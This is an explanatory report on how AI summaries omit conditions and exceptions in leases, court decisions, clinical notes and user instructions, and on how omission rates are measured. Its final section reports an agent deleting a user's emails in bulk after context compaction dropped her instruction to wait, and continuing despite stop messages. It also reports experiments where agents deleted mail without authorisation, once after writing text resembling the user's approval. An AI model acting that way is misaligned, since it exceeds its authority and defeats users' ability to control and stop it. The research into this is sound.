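# Omission errors when AI summarizes documents that carry legal obligations

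## What counts as an omission, and why does it matter in a binding document?

An omission is something that the source (the full document, conversation or record) establishes and the reader needs, but that the summary does not convey. People now use AI to summarize leases, court judgments, hospital records and their own long instructions, and many never open the original. Even if every sentence in the summary is correct, a missing condition, exception or clause can leave the reader with a wrong idea of what she has to do.

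The standard account of summarizing comes from Sparck Jones (1998), whose *Automatic summarising* describes a summary as a reduction of a source text that selects or generalises what is important in it. Important content includes both what is essential and what is salient, meaning what someone is likely to judge worth including. In a news story the two mostly coincide. Sparck Jones expected fairly shallow methods to work for that reason, because writers stress and repeat what they want readers to take in. This assumption fits contracts poorly, because a drafter usually states an exception only once, in a subordinate clause, and the exception is still binding.

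### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summarizer copies sentences, or parts of them, from the source. An abstractive one writes new sentences, which is mostly what the language models behind today's assistants do. Dewri (2025) explains in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* that the model splits the document and the user's question into small fragments called tokens, calculates how they relate to one another, computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, and repeats the process. The output depends on the source but may not keep its wording, so "might" can become "will", and "written" can disappear from "written consent".

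Copying text prevents that kind of slippage inside a sentence, but the summary can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made from 100 news articles, and 30% had at least one problem. One article covered an Indian army team that planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest. A system copied the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" and put it directly before "to clean up the trash", so the climbers appeared to have died cleaning. The 30% figure comes from older systems summarizing news, but any system that copies sentences out of a document separates them from the text around them.

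In a contract, the meaning of one clause may depend on another. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, studied non-disclosure agreements and described what they call negation by exception, in which a general ban comes first and an "except" phrase then turns part of it into a permission. For example, a recipient may be barred from disclosing confidential information to anyone except its employees. Of the 61 agreements they examined for this pattern, 59% had at least one case where the ban and the exception were in the same passage, and 44% had at least one where they were separated, sometimes by pages. A summary that copies the ban exactly but omits the exception leaves the reader believing that the contract forbids something it allows.

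### Selection and omission

Any summary has to leave things out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with the short summaries that clinicians wrote of the same stays. About 64% of the sentences were not reflected in the summaries at all. This figure is rough, because a language model did the matching and agreed only moderately with human annotators. Much of the omitted material is like "all other systems reviewed and are negative", which readers don't need.

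To distinguish omission from ordinary selection, Lin and colleagues count a sentence as omitted if a clinician would probably have included its content, which makes it salient, and the summary doesn't cover it. The coverage test works for any document, but salience needs a stricter standard when the text binds someone, because custom shows only what writers tend to include, while a tenant is bound by the whole lease. A better test is to count missing content as an omission if it would change what the reader must, may or must not do, and as selection otherwise.

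What counts as an omission depends on who is reading. Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *What to Read in a Contract?*, sorted sentences from lease agreements into things a party must, can and cannot do, and asked three lawyers to judge which mattered more. When comparing a right with a prohibition, the lawyers judged the right more important in 39% of comparisons for tenants and 56% for landlords. A single summary of a lease will therefore serve one side better than the other. A summary based on such a ranking also has to leave out whatever falls below a cut-off, and any duties left out are still binding.

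Whether an omission matters also depends on what the reader does next. Sparck Jones listed several uses for summaries, including prompting someone to read the source and replacing it. The line "the lease restricts subletting, see clause 14" leaves out almost all of the rule. This does little harm to a tenant who then reads clause 14, but a tenant who relies on the summary alone won't learn the rest of the rule.

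The words "something the source establishes" raise a harder difficulty. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled examples from ContractNLI by strict logic, asking only what the contract's words guarantee. Their two annotators agreed 81% of the time. One contract covered information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Most readers would think this includes something said aloud, but on the strict standard that takes an extra assumption. Dewri describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked whether the engineering association IEEE would honour a request to erase personal data under European law. It answered yes and explained how to apply, but mentioned the exceptions to that right only after the prompt also asked for a comprehensive answer. The reader needed those exceptions, but it is arguable whether IEEE's privacy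 policy established them, since it merely refers to the regulation that contains them.

### One clause, taken apart

Most cases are less delicate. Take an invented clause from a lease:

> The tenant shall not sublet the flat, except to a family member with the landlord's prior written consent, requested at least 30 days beforehand.

The operative elements of a binding statement are the parts that change who must do what. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter the Gifford Archives publish online, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright listed six components of any prescription: its character (ought, may or must not), its content, its condition of application, the authority that issues it, the subject it addresses and the occasion it covers. In the subletting clause, the subject is the tenant, the character is "must not" and the content is subletting the flat. The exception turns "must not"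 into "may" for one group of people, provided the landlord consents in writing before the move, on a request made 30 days ahead.

Now remove the elements one at a time, or in one case weaken them.

| Kind of loss | What remains in the summary | What the tenant wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole item | Nothing on subletting | The lease sets no limit on subletting |
| Negation | "The tenant shall sublet the flat, except to a family member…" | She has a duty to find a subtenant |
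| Exception | "The tenant shall not sublet the flat." | Her sister can never take the flat, even if the landlord would agree |
| Condition | "The tenant shall not sublet the flat, except to a family member." | Her sister can move in without anyone's consent |
| Strength of duty | "The tenant should not sublet the flat, except…" | The clause is advice, and ignoring it is no breach |
| Scope | "The tenant shall not sublet the flat, except with the landlord's prior written consent…" | The exception covers a colleague as well as a relative |
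| Amount or deadline | "…with the landlord's prior written consent." | A request the week before is early enough |

Smaller omissions cause the same kinds of harm. If the summary drops "written", a phone call seems to be enough. If it drops "prior", she may think the landlord can consent after her sister has moved in, as long as she asked in time. Deleting "except" gives "The tenant shall not sublet the flat to a family member with the landlord's prior written consent", which forbids the case the lease allows.

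Leaving out the party counts as a loss of scope because it makes it less clear whom the rule applies to. In this clause the omission does little harm, since hardly anyone but the tenant could sublet and "no subletting of the flat" is clear enough. In a clause about who repairs the boiler, it would remove the main point. A summary can also lose scope by omitting a definition from elsewhere in the document. If the lease defines "family member" on its first page as a spouse or child, a summary that leaves out the definition can reproduce the subletting clause word for word and still leave the tenant thinking that her sister qualifies.

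Von Wright gives a reason to doubt that a careful reader could fill in missing conditions by common sense. Some orders apply whenever there is an opportunity to carry them out, and this condition doesn't need to be stated. An order to shut a window, for example, presupposes that the window is open. Other orders depend on a further fact, such as an order to shut the window if it starts raining. That order has to mention rain because a reader couldn't infer it from the act of shutting a window. The landlord's consent is a condition of this second type, so a tenant who reads only "except to a family member" can't tell that a condition is missing.

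The two omissions also cause opposite errors. If the summary leaves out the condition, the tenant does more than the lease allows, and the landlord will probably let her know. If it leaves out the exception, she turns her sister away unnecessarily, and the mistake may never come to light because no one complains.

### Omission and hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. In principle it is the reverse of an omission, but the table shows that the two overlap. Dropping "not" leaves a false sentence, which imposes a duty to sublet that appears nowhere in the lease. Dropping the exception is less visible but also leaves a false sentence, because the summary states a flat ban and the lease makes an exception for relatives. The same would be true if the lease introduced the exception with "unless" and the summarizer stopped just before that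 word. Only omitting the whole item leaves a summary in which every sentence is true.

American securities law has terms for this contrast. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing, from half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information. The law firm Patterson Belknap, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, quotes the Court's illustration, in which a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake commits a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert tells a half-truth. The ruling concerns what companies tell investors and does not govern AI summaries, but the distinction fits them well. The missing subletting clause is a pure omission, and "the tenant shall not sublet the flat" is a half-truth.

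The difference matters in practice to anyone checking a summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that an omitted fact leaves no text in the output to inspect. A reviewer who compares each sentence of the summary with the lease will catch "the tenant shall sublet", but has no sentence to check if the summary leaves the clause out altogether.

Researchers define omission in different ways. A scheme for judging financial summaries in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counts a dropped negation as a hallucination, along with dropped hedges that make a tentative claim definite. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for legal AI, lists "exception omission" as a type of hallucination; one of its examples discusses liability for breach of contract without mentioning the exemption for force majeure (events outside a party's control). *Understanding LLM Behavior in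 Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) measures omission by counting the factual entities that appear in a human-written reference summary but not in the machine's version. This measure misses anything the reference also leaves out, such as a 30-day period, and it misses a dropped "not" because the word isn't an entity.

It is cleaner to classify a loss by what is missing from the source, and to ask separately whether the remaining text is false. A lost "not" then always counts as a loss of negation, even if studies categorize it differently. Readers also need to know the units of published rates to compare them. Lin and colleagues cite one evaluation that found 46 omissions across 147 summaries and another that found omissions in 47% of summaries, while their own rate is 5.6 omissions per summary.

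### Four kinds of source

Requests, contracts, court decisions and clinical notes do not bind in the same way. Von Wright held that requests and advice are related to commands and prohibitions but are not norms. This report groups all four kinds of text together because in each case someone acts on the text and may later have to answer for it.

A user who tells an AI agent "do not delete anything until I confirm" has issued a conditional ban, much like the subletting clause. If the agent continues from a summary of the conversation that omits this line, it may delete the user's files. Court decisions have the same structure. In *Macquarie* the Court held that a company's failure to disclose certain required information cannot support a private claim under one anti-fraud rule when the failure does not make any statement misleading. Without the part after "when", investors seem to have lost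 every such claim, although the Court expressly left open those based on half-truths.

Clinical notes fit the test less neatly because they contain mostly facts, not instructions. But a fact such as a penicillin allergy changes what the next doctor may prescribe, and that doctor is responsible for the prescription whether or not the summary mentions the allergy. In all four cases the person is held to what the source says, while the summary may have no authority. The Supreme Court, for example, issues its decisions with a summary, called the syllabus, and a notice that the syllabus "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court".

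## How can an omission rate be measured?

An omission rate is the share of a source's units that a summary fails to convey. To calculate one, an evaluator lists the units in the source, grades how much each matters, decides whether the summary conveys each one, divides the number omitted by the number listed, and reports how uncertain the result is. Two careful evaluators can get very different rates for the same summary because they made different decisions in the first three steps.

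### Listing, grading and checking

A unit can be a sentence, a fact or an operative element. Lin and colleagues used sentences in their hospital study because software splits a text into sentences the same way every time and keeps the wording. A language model that extracts facts may drop or alter details. For a contract, sentences are too coarse. The subletting clause is one sentence, and a summary can include its ban but omit the mention of the landlord's consent. An evaluator who counts sentences must still mark the whole clause as kept or lost.

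The list should come from the source alone. Fox, Markham and colleagues followed this rule for medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). A language model read each transcript, without seeing any note of the consultation, and listed single facts, each with a short supporting quotation. Further model calls then checked the list for unsupported, trivial and missing items. For 27 consultations that the team had scripted, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the team's own lists.

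It also wrote longer lists, with about 42 facts per consultation against the authors' 24. A longer list changes the denominator, so a summary that loses three facts found on both lists has an omission rate of 12.5% on the short list and 7% on the long one. Fox and colleagues dealt with this by marking the facts whose absence would lead a competent clinician to find the note deficient, which brought the averages down to between 25 and 33. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which proposes a similar score for long model-written answers, notes that mistakes in the list also affect the result.

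The denominator of an omission rate has to include every item on the list, even those the summary never mentions. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) scores summaries by the attributes they preserve and always divides by the total number of attributes found in the source. If an evaluator counted only the clauses that the summary mentions, a summarizer could improve its score by dropping a clause completely instead of dropping half of it.

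Evaluators should also grade the importance of each obligation before anyone reads the summary, because knowing what is missing may tempt them to decide that it didn't matter much.

The last decision is whether the summary conveys each unit. A sensible standard is that a reader with only the summary could recover the unit's substance, whatever the wording. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) applies this standard to context compaction, in which a short summary replaces an AI agent's long working history. A language model receives the summary and a list of the user's constraints and labels each constraint preserved, dropped or contradicted. The model labeled only 3 of 269 constraints contradicted, and the study counts those as dropped.

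The model in that test isn't given the original conversation. Withholding it avoids an error that Fox and colleagues found when they deleted a fact from a note and used a model to check that it was gone. When the model also had the transcript, it reported that the fact was still in the note, because the fact was in the transcript.

### One lease, five rates

Suppose a lease has five clauses with four elements each, and a housing lawyer grades four of the 20 elements as critical. The critical ones are in italics.

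| Clause | Elements | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Tenant pays rent; *£900*; by bank transfer; on the first of each month | By bank transfer |
| Boiler | Landlord repairs it; within seven days; after a report; unless the tenant caused the damage | Nothing |
| Subletting | *Tenant may not sublet*; except to a family member; for up to three months; *with the landlord's written consent* | The landlord's written consent |
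| Ending the lease | Tenant may end it; after the first six months; *two months' notice*; in writing | Two months' notice |
| Deposit | Landlord returns it; within 14 days; counted from the end of the lease; less the cost of any damage | Nothing |

The summary has lost three elements in three different clauses, and two of the three are critical. That gives five different omission rates.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
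|---|---|---|
| Per element | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Per clause (at least one element lost) | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Per critical element | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Weighted by severity (critical = 3, other = 1) | (2×3 + 1×1) ÷ (4×3 + 16×1) = 7 ÷ 28 | 25% |
| Per document (at least one element lost) | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All five figures are correct. A company selling the summarizer could advertise 15%, and a critic could reply that every lease it had summarized was incomplete. The 50% is probably the most useful figure for the tenant, because it measures how much of what could really hurt her is missing. She can use the per-document rate to judge whether she can skip reading the lease, and here she can't. The per-element rate is better for comparing two summarizers, because it reflects small improvements that leave the per-document rate at 100%.

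The weighted rate depends on the weight chosen for critical elements. With a weight of 10, the rate is 37.5%, and as the weight grows, it approaches 50%, the rate for critical elements alone. The grades are also debatable. If a second lawyer graded the six-month minimum as critical too, the same summary would have omitted two of five critical elements, or 40%.

The omission rate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the text. In the table, "the landlord's written consent" is one element. If the evaluator had listed "written" separately, the same deletion would count as two losses, and the per-element rate would be 4 of 21, or 19%. Evaluators therefore have to set the rule for splitting in advance and apply it to every summary they compare.

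Some published percentages that look like omission rates are actually omissions as a share of all errors. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues examined notes by three commercial ambient scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors they confirmed, and 15.4% of the notes contained an omission. Only the 15.4% is a per-document omission rate. The 23.1% would rise if the scribes invented fewer facts but omitted as many as before.

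### Long documents and small samples

A low omission rate per element can still mean a high rate per document. If a summarizer has a 3% chance of omitting each of a lease's 40 elements, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps all 40 is 0.97^40, or about 30%. About 70% of summaries of such leases would therefore omit at least one element.

Real losses are unlikely to be independent, since a summarizer that skips a clause loses everything in it. Suppose the 40 elements are in ten clauses of four, and the summarizer keeps or drops each clause whole. The loss per element is still 3%, but about 74% of leases are summarized with no elements missing (0.97 to the tenth power). Since summarizers with the same per-element rate can have different per-document rates, an evaluator should measure the per-document rate directly.

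A small sample can contain no omissions even when the summarizer sometimes makes them. Suppose an evaluator checks 300 independent elements and finds no omissions. A summarizer that omits 1% of elements would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so at the usual 95% confidence level the evaluator can say only that the true rate is below about 1%. (When a test finds no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.) At a true rate of 1% per element, about a third of summaries of 40-element leases would still be missing something.

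Even that is optimistic if the 300 elements come from 15 leases, because elements from the same lease tend to be kept or omitted together. The usual remedy is to resample whole documents. A computer repeatedly draws a random set of leases from the sample, recalculates the rate each time and reports the range in which most of the results fall. Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations in their study of scribes. Their 95% interval for the share of suspected errors that reviewers upheld was about 3.2 percentage points wide, twice the width they got by treating the suspected errors as independent.

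Such an interval doesn't account for how strict the reviewer is. In the same study, a language model reviewed 1,295 suspected errors of all kinds twice, with the same evidence and settings. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any suspected error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Fox and colleagues don't regard either figure as the true one. A rate published without the reviewer's instructions is very hard to interpret.

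### Why a human summary is a poor answer key

Making a list of units takes work, so for years researchers have used the shortcut of having a person write a reference summary and scoring the machine's summary by how closely it resembles that one. A common score, ROUGE, counts shared words and phrases, which makes it badly suited to legally binding text. If a summary copied the subletting clause from the first section but dropped the word "not", it would still share 23 of the clause's 24 words.

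*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) compared ROUGE with a direct count of omitted facts in summaries of doctor-patient conversations. For summaries by GPT-4, neither ROUGE nor BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of words, correlated significantly with the count. Both correlated weakly with it for summaries by the less capable GPT-3.5, so they may have been more useful when summaries were worse.

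Better text comparison would not solve the problem, because the reference itself leaves out some of the source. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of staged consultations, one British and one American. All 98 differed from the transcript in ways that could change how the patient is understood or treated. The British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the American notes 7.1. Over half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Others were errors or lost hedges, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

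If a clinician's note that omits facts is used as the reference for scoring, a machine summary can get full marks while omitting the same facts and gets no credit for including them.

The figure of 98 out of 98 calls for some caution because a single language model did the auditing and applied a strict rule, the British notes were meant to be brief, and a clinician may leave something out for good reason. Fox and colleagues also build evaluation tools commercially. But the audit found seven to eleven material discrepancies in the average note. Even if it was wrong about most of them and some notes had no faults, the notes would still be unreliable as reference summaries.

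### Do graders agree on what matters?

Two people who grade the same list will agree on some items by luck, especially if most items get the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Figures from Lin and colleagues can be used to illustrate how kappa is calculated. Two clinicians independently reviewed 250 sentences that the team's software had flagged as missing from AI-written hospital summaries, and judged whether each was a clinically meaningful omission. Both said yes to 71 and no to 109, so they agreed on 180, or 72%. One said yes to 46.8% of the sentences and the other to 38%. If they had answered at random at these rates, both would have said yes 17.8% of the time and no 33% of the time, for a chance agreement of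 50.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.508) ÷ (1 − 0.508), or 0.43.

The same clinicians also judged 250 sentences that a different method had selected. This time they agreed slightly more often, on 73.6%, but kappa was only 0.18. Both rejected most of these sentences, so they would have agreed on 67.7% by chance.

Disagreement of this size changes the omission count. Lin and colleagues report an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, counting every sentence that at least one clinician confirmed. If both have to confirm it, the average is 2.8. The clinicians reviewed only the ten highest-ranked sentences for each summary, out of roughly 580 in the patient's record, so the study doesn't establish how much important content was missing in total. Clinicians usually rejected a sentence because it wasn't important enough, and less often because the summary already covered it, so importance seems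 harder to judge than coverage.

Written definitions of each grade of importance probably help graders agree. Fox and colleagues had two successive versions of one developer's language model grade 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral without any guidance. The models agreed on 66% of the details, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. Most of the disagreement was in one direction. One model graded 52 details as supporting, and the other graded 37 of those as critical.

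The team then wrote a rubric. A detail is critical if a competent doctor who lacked it might act differently, or if losing it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if its loss only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. Graders who are unsure between two grades choose the lower one. Using this rubric, two models from different developers agreed with a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details.

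The rise in kappa from 0.18 to 0.66 can't be attributed to the rubric alone, because the graders and the items also changed. When Fox and colleagues used the rubric with the original, harder set-up, which matched details from separately written lists, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. That suggests a real but smaller improvement.

The rubric also made grading more severe. One model graded 64% of a set of details as critical with the rubric and 51% without it, so using the rubric changes the denominator of any rate for critical elements. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to 32 confirmed errors in scribes' notes. They gave the same grade as the models in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away.

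A lease would need its own rubric, and the medical one could serve as a model. The first question could be whether a tenant who didn't know about an element missing from the summary might breach the lease, lose money or give up a right.

### Four ways to score a summary

The most direct method is to ask experts to rate summaries. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes PDSQI-9, a scale on which doctors rate AI-written summaries of medical notes for nine qualities, including thoroughness. A summary scores 5 for thoroughness if it omits nothing relevant, 3 if it has one "pertinent" omission and 1 if it has more than one. An omission is pertinent if the information would prompt the reader to do something. For example, if a specialist recommends that the family doctor order a bone scan, leaving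 this out is pertinent. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, leaving that out is not pertinent, because the family doctor would find it useful to know but doesn't have to act.

This is close to the test for binding text, and a rating can reflect context that a list would miss. But the scale is coarse at the bottom. The lease summary above, which lost two of the four critical elements, would score 1, the same as a summary that lost all four.

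Seven physicians carried out 779 evaluations with PDSQI-9. The overall reliability was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867, but that figure describes scores averaged over several raters. The team had also deliberately produced some bad summaries, which helped because raters agree more easily when quality varies a lot. For thoroughness alone, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.42. The physicians' thoroughness scores also varied more when the notes were longer, which is discouraging for rating summaries of long contracts. Each evaluation took about ten minutes, for notes of around 3,000 words.

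Fact lists take longer to set up but show exactly what is missing. MED-OMIT introduced the method for medical summaries. A language model extracts facts from a conversation between doctor and patient, checks each against the summary, and gives every omitted fact a penalty of 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise. In one example, where the patient complains of fatigue, the penalty is 1 for omitting her low haemoglobin and 0.1 for omitting her trip to Vermont.

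Fixed categories can undervalue a fact that points to an unlikely diagnosis, so Schumacher and colleagues added a second score for uniqueness. The model groups the facts that support or count against each possible diagnosis for the same underlying reason, and a fact in a group of n scores 1/n. Fever and chills might share a group, and a doctor who reads about one can manage without the other. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only sign of a Listeria infection, it scores 1 even though it looks trivial. Each omitted fact receives the higher of its two scores, and the total for the summary is the sum:

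total = Σ max(importance, uniqueness), over all omitted facts

In a contract, most exceptions are facts of the lettuce kind.

The total is a weighted count, so a long conversation can have a higher total than a short one because it has more content to lose. On the importance scores alone, the lease summary would get 2.1, with 1 for each of its two critical losses and 0.1 for the bank transfer. To get a rate, an evaluator has to divide this by the combined weight of all 20 elements. If the four critical elements count 1 each and the other 16 count 0.1 each, the combined weight is 5.6 and the rate is 37.5%.

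Three doctors checked 330 of MED-OMIT's decisions about facts. They agreed with 80% of its decisions on whether the summary had omitted the fact and 89.3% of those on how important the fact was. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw the model's importance grade already filled in and changed it only if they disagreed. MED-OMIT also counts a partly conveyed fact as omitted, so a summary that changes "severe pain" to "pain" is scored as if it had left out the whole fact. Listing operative elements separately avoids much of this problem, because a deadline or an exception then has its own line.

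Checklists replace the list of facts with yes-or-no questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes some that suit binding text well, such as whether the summary presents conditional or uncertain information as definite, and whether it states that something happened when the source explicitly denies it. These would catch a lost "if" or "not", but not a clause that is missing altogether. To catch that, the evaluator needs questions drawn from the source, such as "Does the summary say that the landlord must consent in writing?", which turn the checklist into a fact list. Fox and colleagues also found that language models are much better at answering specific questions like this than at noticing omissions unprompted.

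The contents of a checklist can affect the results more than the choice of grader. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had language models grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. A report passed only if it met every item on a checklist. Correct reports passed 96 to 98% of the time when a person wrote the checklist, but only 2 to 8% of the time when a model wrote it, mainly because the model's checklists included items that the task didn't require, such as advice on fixing the weakness. Changing the grading model changed the results by only a few points.

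A checklist's errors add up as it gets longer. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of good summaries, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% of good summaries pass all ten. Having a model revise the checklist to reduce these errors is risky. One checklist in the study included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. When a model revised the list, it deleted this question as "vague", and the share of unforeseen omissions that the checklist caught fell from 100% to between 8 and 25%.

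The remaining method tests whether someone can still do a later task from the summary, whatever its wording. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to predict heart failure from hospital admission notes, and then from summaries of those notes. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random patient with heart failure above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was about 0.94 with the full notes, which averaged 412 words, and 0.90 with the shortest summaries, which averaged 87. An AI judge had rated the shortest summaries best for factual accuracy, but they were the least useful for prediction, so the task revealed a loss that the ratings had missed.

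A good result on one task is weak evidence of how well a summary supports others. Signs of heart failure appear in many parts of a note, so a summary can omit several and still support the prediction. The score would hardly change if every summary left out a penicillin allergy. Similarly, a tenant who reads a lease summary that omits the need for the landlord's consent to long-term guests can correctly say when the rent is due, but if asked whether her sister may stay for two months, she will say yes without mentioning consent.

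*KEEP-Bench* (2026) comes closer to what binding text requires, because it includes questions whose correct answer changes with the conditions. Its prompt includes an instruction to keep the condition whenever the answer depends on it. But the summarizer receives the question before summarizing, whereas a tenant usually has a summary of her lease long before she knows what she will need to ask.

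## Do summaries keep every item and condition of a request?

Summaries often omit parts of a request, and they lose the conditions attached to a task more easily than the task itself. Most of the evidence concerns AI agents that summarize their own instructions partway through a job. Evidence is limited for emails with several questions, action items from meetings and requests for records.

### Context compaction and side constraints

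A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent on a long task fills this window with the user's messages, its own replies and the results of its actions, such as the contents of every file it opens. Before the window overflows, a language model called the compactor writes a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out. The full conversation may still be stored on disk, but the agent doesn't work from it.

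Agents now routinely compact their histories. They usually do so when the context window is 90 to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, though *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that start well before that because models become less reliable as their input grows. In experiments that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Context Compaction*, language models cut histories of about 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860 tokens.

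Wang and colleagues studied what happens to side constraints, which are a user's standing instructions about how the agent may do a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Sarah that he is running late, and adds that from now on he wants to see every draft before it goes out. A summary that omits the second instruction can still fully describe the task of telling Sarah, but the agent could then send that email and all later ones without showing him the drafts.

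### The deleted emails

In February 2026, a summary seems to have dropped a condition set by Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), she told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent summarizes its earlier context, and "it lost my original instruction".

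The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Her screenshot shows that she sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept running commands. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent to stop it. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Fortune* that her post about it drew close to 10 million views and that speakers discussed it on the main stage at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

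The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue. It is probably incomplete. She sent the stop messages after the deletions had begun, so the compaction she describes can't have removed those messages. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but might have missed some.

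According to LatestLY, the agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had broken it. This is weak evidence against Yue's account, because she had reminded the agent of her instruction when she asked what had happened, and a model can write a plausible confession from whatever is in the conversation at that point.

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The software did not block the delete command, so only the instruction restrained the agent. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The agent then received a neutral message such as "Keep going."

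| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

In Wang and colleagues' example session, the summary omitted the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

The summary kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted something in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the constraint was missing (37%).

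These numbers are less certain than they look because the 100 sessions came from only 20 runs. The team continued each compacted run five times, with a differently worded message each time. The "0 of 100" before compaction is therefore 0 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The comparison between 30 and 13 is better controlled because both groups of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes and differed only in the reminder.

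Restating a rule doesn't always fix the problem, as the 13 remaining cases show. In one session, the agent wrote itself text resembling the user's approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete command in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. This probably happened because the summary still misdescribed the task.

### How many constraints survive

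To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, such as a ban on opening a confidential folder and a rule to give measurements in metric units. They inserted each one into long histories of chats, research tasks, and sessions in which an agent used software tools. In the standard set-up, the constraint appeared once, in the user's first message, with the words "For the rest of this session".

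Retention here means the share of constraints that the summary still conveys as instructions. A language model judged retention, and on 50 summaries its judgments always matched those of a person who hadn't seen its answers.

On average the compactors retained 17% of the constraints. That figure is the mean of 24 results that differ enormously, as this selection shows.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
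|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a constraints heading | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a constraints heading | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model that the team tested on longer, 220,000-token histories, retained about half the constraints overall. Excluding this model, the average would be 6%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in research tasks but 6.7% in chats, so its overall result doesn't show that a good enough model solves the problem. The prompt with a constraints heading, which OpenClaw uses, tells the compactor to list any constraints the user has mentioned.

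The chat histories are the least realistic. Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics, and few people give an instruction that has to last through that many. The 100,000-token research histories needed no joining, but gpt-oss-120b still lost at least four in five of their constraints.

A constraint in the summary is no use if the agent ignores it, and an agent may do the right thing by luck without it. Wang and colleagues therefore asked a model to choose between two actions, only one of which obeyed the constraint, and calculated a second measure from the share of correct choices, or compliance:

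effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance with no constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint restated after the summary − compliance with no constraint)

An effective retention of 1 means that compaction caused no loss, and 0 means the model behaved as if the user had never given the instruction. For example, with gpt-oss-120b and the constraints heading, the model chose correctly 60.7% of the time after compaction in the tool-use sessions, compared with 46.1% with no constraint and 98.4% when the constraint came right after the summary. Effective retention was therefore (60.7 − 46.1) ÷ (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%. Small differences in this measure mean little, since a method that retained no constraints still scored 7.5%.

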